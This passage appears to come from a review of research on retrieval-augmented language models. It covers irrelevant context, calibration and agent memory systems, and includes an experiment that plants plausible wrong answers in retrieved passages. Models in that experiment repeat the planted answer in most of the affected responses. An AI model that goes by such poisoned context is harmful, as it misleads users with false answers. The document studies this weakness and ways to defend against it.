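Irrelevant text can also make a model get a question wrong that it would otherwise answer correctly. In *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) give an example in which Llama-2-13B was asked who plays Jason in the TV series "General Hospital". Without documents, the model correctly named Steve Burton. Given a retrieved passage about an actor named Jason who was known for a different role, it answered incorrectly.

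Randomly chosen passages cut the model's accuracy by more than ten points on average over five question sets. Even Google's top result lowered accuracy on two sets that call for common-sense reasoning or rough estimates. In a sample of errors on Natural Questions, the passage contained the wrong answer 77% of the time when it was a low-ranked search result, but only 37% of the time when it was random. Copying therefore doesn't explain all the errors, since random text often led to a wrong answer that it did not contain.

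Yoran and colleagues tried two remedies. The first adds a small model that checks whether the retrieved text supports the answer. If it doesn't, the system discards the text and uses the main model's answer without it. With this filter, Google's top result no longer hurt accuracy on any of the five sets, but the filter also discarded useful passages, which reduced the gains from retrieval. The researchers examined cases in which the filter had rejected helpful text and attributed about half of them to mistakes by the filter.

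The second remedy is to fine-tune the main model on a mixture of good, low-ranked and random passages, for which about 1,000 questions were enough. With random passages, the fine-tuned model did about as well as one trained and tested without retrieval. With Google's top result, it scored 45.7% on Natural Questions, compared with at most 42.4% for the much larger Llama-2-70B without such training. With both remedies, the system falls back on the model's memory, so it leaves no more questions unanswered, but it also doesn't warn the user when that memory is wrong.

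### Passages that support a wrong answer

A retrieved passage may also be false. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested three small models with 3.8 to 8 billion weights on the same questions under different conditions. Each question came with five passages. In the "missing" condition, none contained the answer. In the "misleading" condition, Setiawan replaced the correct answer in one passage with a plausible wrong one. For a question about who sang a certain song, for example, "Tami Lynn" became "Anne Archer".

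When told to abstain if the passages lacked the information, the models answered at most 1% of these questions. That is far better than the 2024 models did in Joren and colleagues' test, but Setiawan's task made abstaining easier. It required every response to include a decision to answer or abstain, which made the option to abstain explicit, and it told the models to use only the passages.

With a misleading passage, the same models answered 41.6% of questions under the same instruction. They repeated the planted name in 63% of those answers and gave the right one in only 3%. Setiawan compared five policies, with results averaged over the models and two question sets.

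| Policy | Answered, misleading passage | Answered, good passages | Right answers lost, good passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only the passages | 58.2% | 91.7% | 0.2% |
| Also abstain if information is missing | 41.6% | 79.3% | 0% (reference) |
| Also reason about sufficiency first | 37.8% | 78.5% | 5.3% |
| Compare with an answer from memory | 13.3% | 33.4% | 49.8% |
| Check the passages against memory | 14.0% | 54.7% | 31.0% |

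The last column shows the number of abstentions on questions that the model answered correctly under the second policy. But switching from the first policy to the second also turned 378 answers based on good passages into abstentions, and 46% of those answers had been right.

Under the fourth and fifth policies, the system asks the model the same question again without any passages. If the model answers confidently, the system compares that answer with the first one or with the passages, and abstains if they conflict. This catches most misleading passages but loses a third to a half of the right answers, because the models' memories are poor. The models could answer only 12% of the questions with misleading passages correctly from memory.

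Some of these failures come from missing information rather than a flaw in the model. A model with no prior knowledge of the singer cannot tell from the passages alone whether "Tami Lynn" or "Anne Archer" is genuine, just as no detector could distinguish the pump's fault from a new setting using only its readings. Unless the edit left a visible flaw, a rule that used only the passages and rejected the false version would also reject the true one. A sufficiency check doesn't help either, because Joren and colleagues' definition counts a passage with a wrong answer as sufficient. The system needs another source of information, such as a second document from an independent author.

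### Confidence under noise

A second document helps only if the model reacts to the disagreement. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *NOVA* by asking four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to give their confidence in each answer. They measured the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. If a model gives 90% confidence on a group of questions and gets 60% right, the gap for that group is 0.3. In ordinary retrieval tests, the average gap exceeded 0.4 for all four models.

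They then gave two of the models a correct passage, either alone or with two unhelpful ones. When the extra passages contradicted the correct one, the models stayed about as confident, but their confidence predicted accuracy much less well. When the extra passages were irrelevant, the models became more confident. This supports Joren and colleagues' suggestion that added text by itself raises confidence, at least in small models.

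To address this, Liu and colleagues fine-tune models on about 2,000 examples that follow three rules. If passages conflict, or if none is helpful, the model should rely on its own knowledge and keep the confidence it would have had without documents. It should ignore irrelevant passages. Before answering, it judges whether each passage is useful. The training lowered the average gap from 0.41 to 0.30, and accuracy held steady or improved in three of the four models.

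The model withholds answers only when an engineer sets a minimum confidence, not as a result of the training alone, and the number of unanswered questions depends on that threshold. A calibration gap of 0.30 is still large, so answers that pass a 90% threshold could be far less than 90% accurate. Falling back on the model's own memory when documents conflict can also cause errors, because the model may ignore a correct document that contradicts outdated information in its memory.

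### Agents that store their own experience

Some agents write their own memories by storing a lesson after each task, and they retrieve similar lessons when they start a new one. For example, an agent that investigates alarms from the pump might trace a reading of 35 degrees to a broken sensor and store the lesson "35 degrees on this pump means a sensor fault". When a bearing later fails at the same temperature, the agent could retrieve that lesson and dismiss the alarm. If nobody corrects the agent, it may store this mistake as another success, which would make the false lesson look better supported.

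The same memory system can improve performance on one kind of task and reduce it on another. In *UMEM*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran two models through streams of tasks with and without ReMem, an earlier memory system. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Task | Qwen3-8B, no memory | Qwen3-8B, ReMem | GPT-5.1, no memory | GPT-5.1, ReMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 51.7 | 61.7 | 40.0 | 30.0 |
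| GPQA (science) | 52.5 | 53.5 | 57.6 | 62.6 |
| HotpotQA (combining facts) | 62.0 | 15.0 | 39.0 | 43.0 |
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 41.0 | 46.3 | 61.9 | 73.1 |

ReMem improved Qwen3-8B's performance in mathematics but cut its HotpotQA score from 62 to 15. The pattern was reversed for GPT-5.1. HotpotQA answers were scored by exact match with the reference answer, so changes in wording could explain part of the drop. Ye and colleagues argue that existing systems store too many details of individual cases and too few principles that apply to other cases.

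Their own system, UMEM, trains a small model to write lessons and tests each candidate on the three most similar questions in its training data. Let $c$ be 1 if the agent solves a question and 0 if it fails, and let $\ell$ be the length of its reasoning. The labels "with" and "without" refer to the new lesson. Its value for one question is

$$\Delta u = c_{\text{with}} - c_{\text{without}} + c_{\text{with}}\,c_{\text{without}}\left(1 - \frac{\ell_{\text{with}}}{\ell_{\text{without}}}\right)$$

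If a lesson corrects the answer to the first question, makes a correct answer to the second wrong, and shortens a correct solution to the third by 20%, the three values are 1, −1 and 0.2, which average about 0.07. A lesson that fits only the original case gets little or no reward.

With Qwen3-8B, UMEM raised the average score from 47.3 without memory to 50.9. The HotpotQA score rose slightly to 63, but the GPQA score fell by half a point. Testing a lesson on three similar questions cannot show whether it misleads the agent on less similar ones, such as a question about a bearing failure when every earlier case was a sensor fault.

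*CoMem* (Shen, Shen and Yao, 2026) uses past failures as warnings. Its agent gets up to three attempts at each training task. If a later attempt succeeds, the agent stores the failed attempt, its explanation of the mistake and the corrected solution as a repaired case. If every attempt fails, it stores the last one as an unrepaired case. For a new task, the system retrieves one case of each kind, and a trained memory model uses them to write warnings about what might go wrong. In the main stage, the agent receives only these warnings, so it cannot copy the old attempts directly.

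Shen and colleagues report gains over earlier memory systems in mathematics, programming and questions that require combining facts. Like Ye and colleagues, they count solved tasks, so their results don't show whether the agent learns when to abstain. Both systems also rely on feedback during training, such as a reference answer or a program's test results, to label each attempt a success or failure. The pump agent would need an engineer to confirm the cause of each alarm before it stored the lesson.
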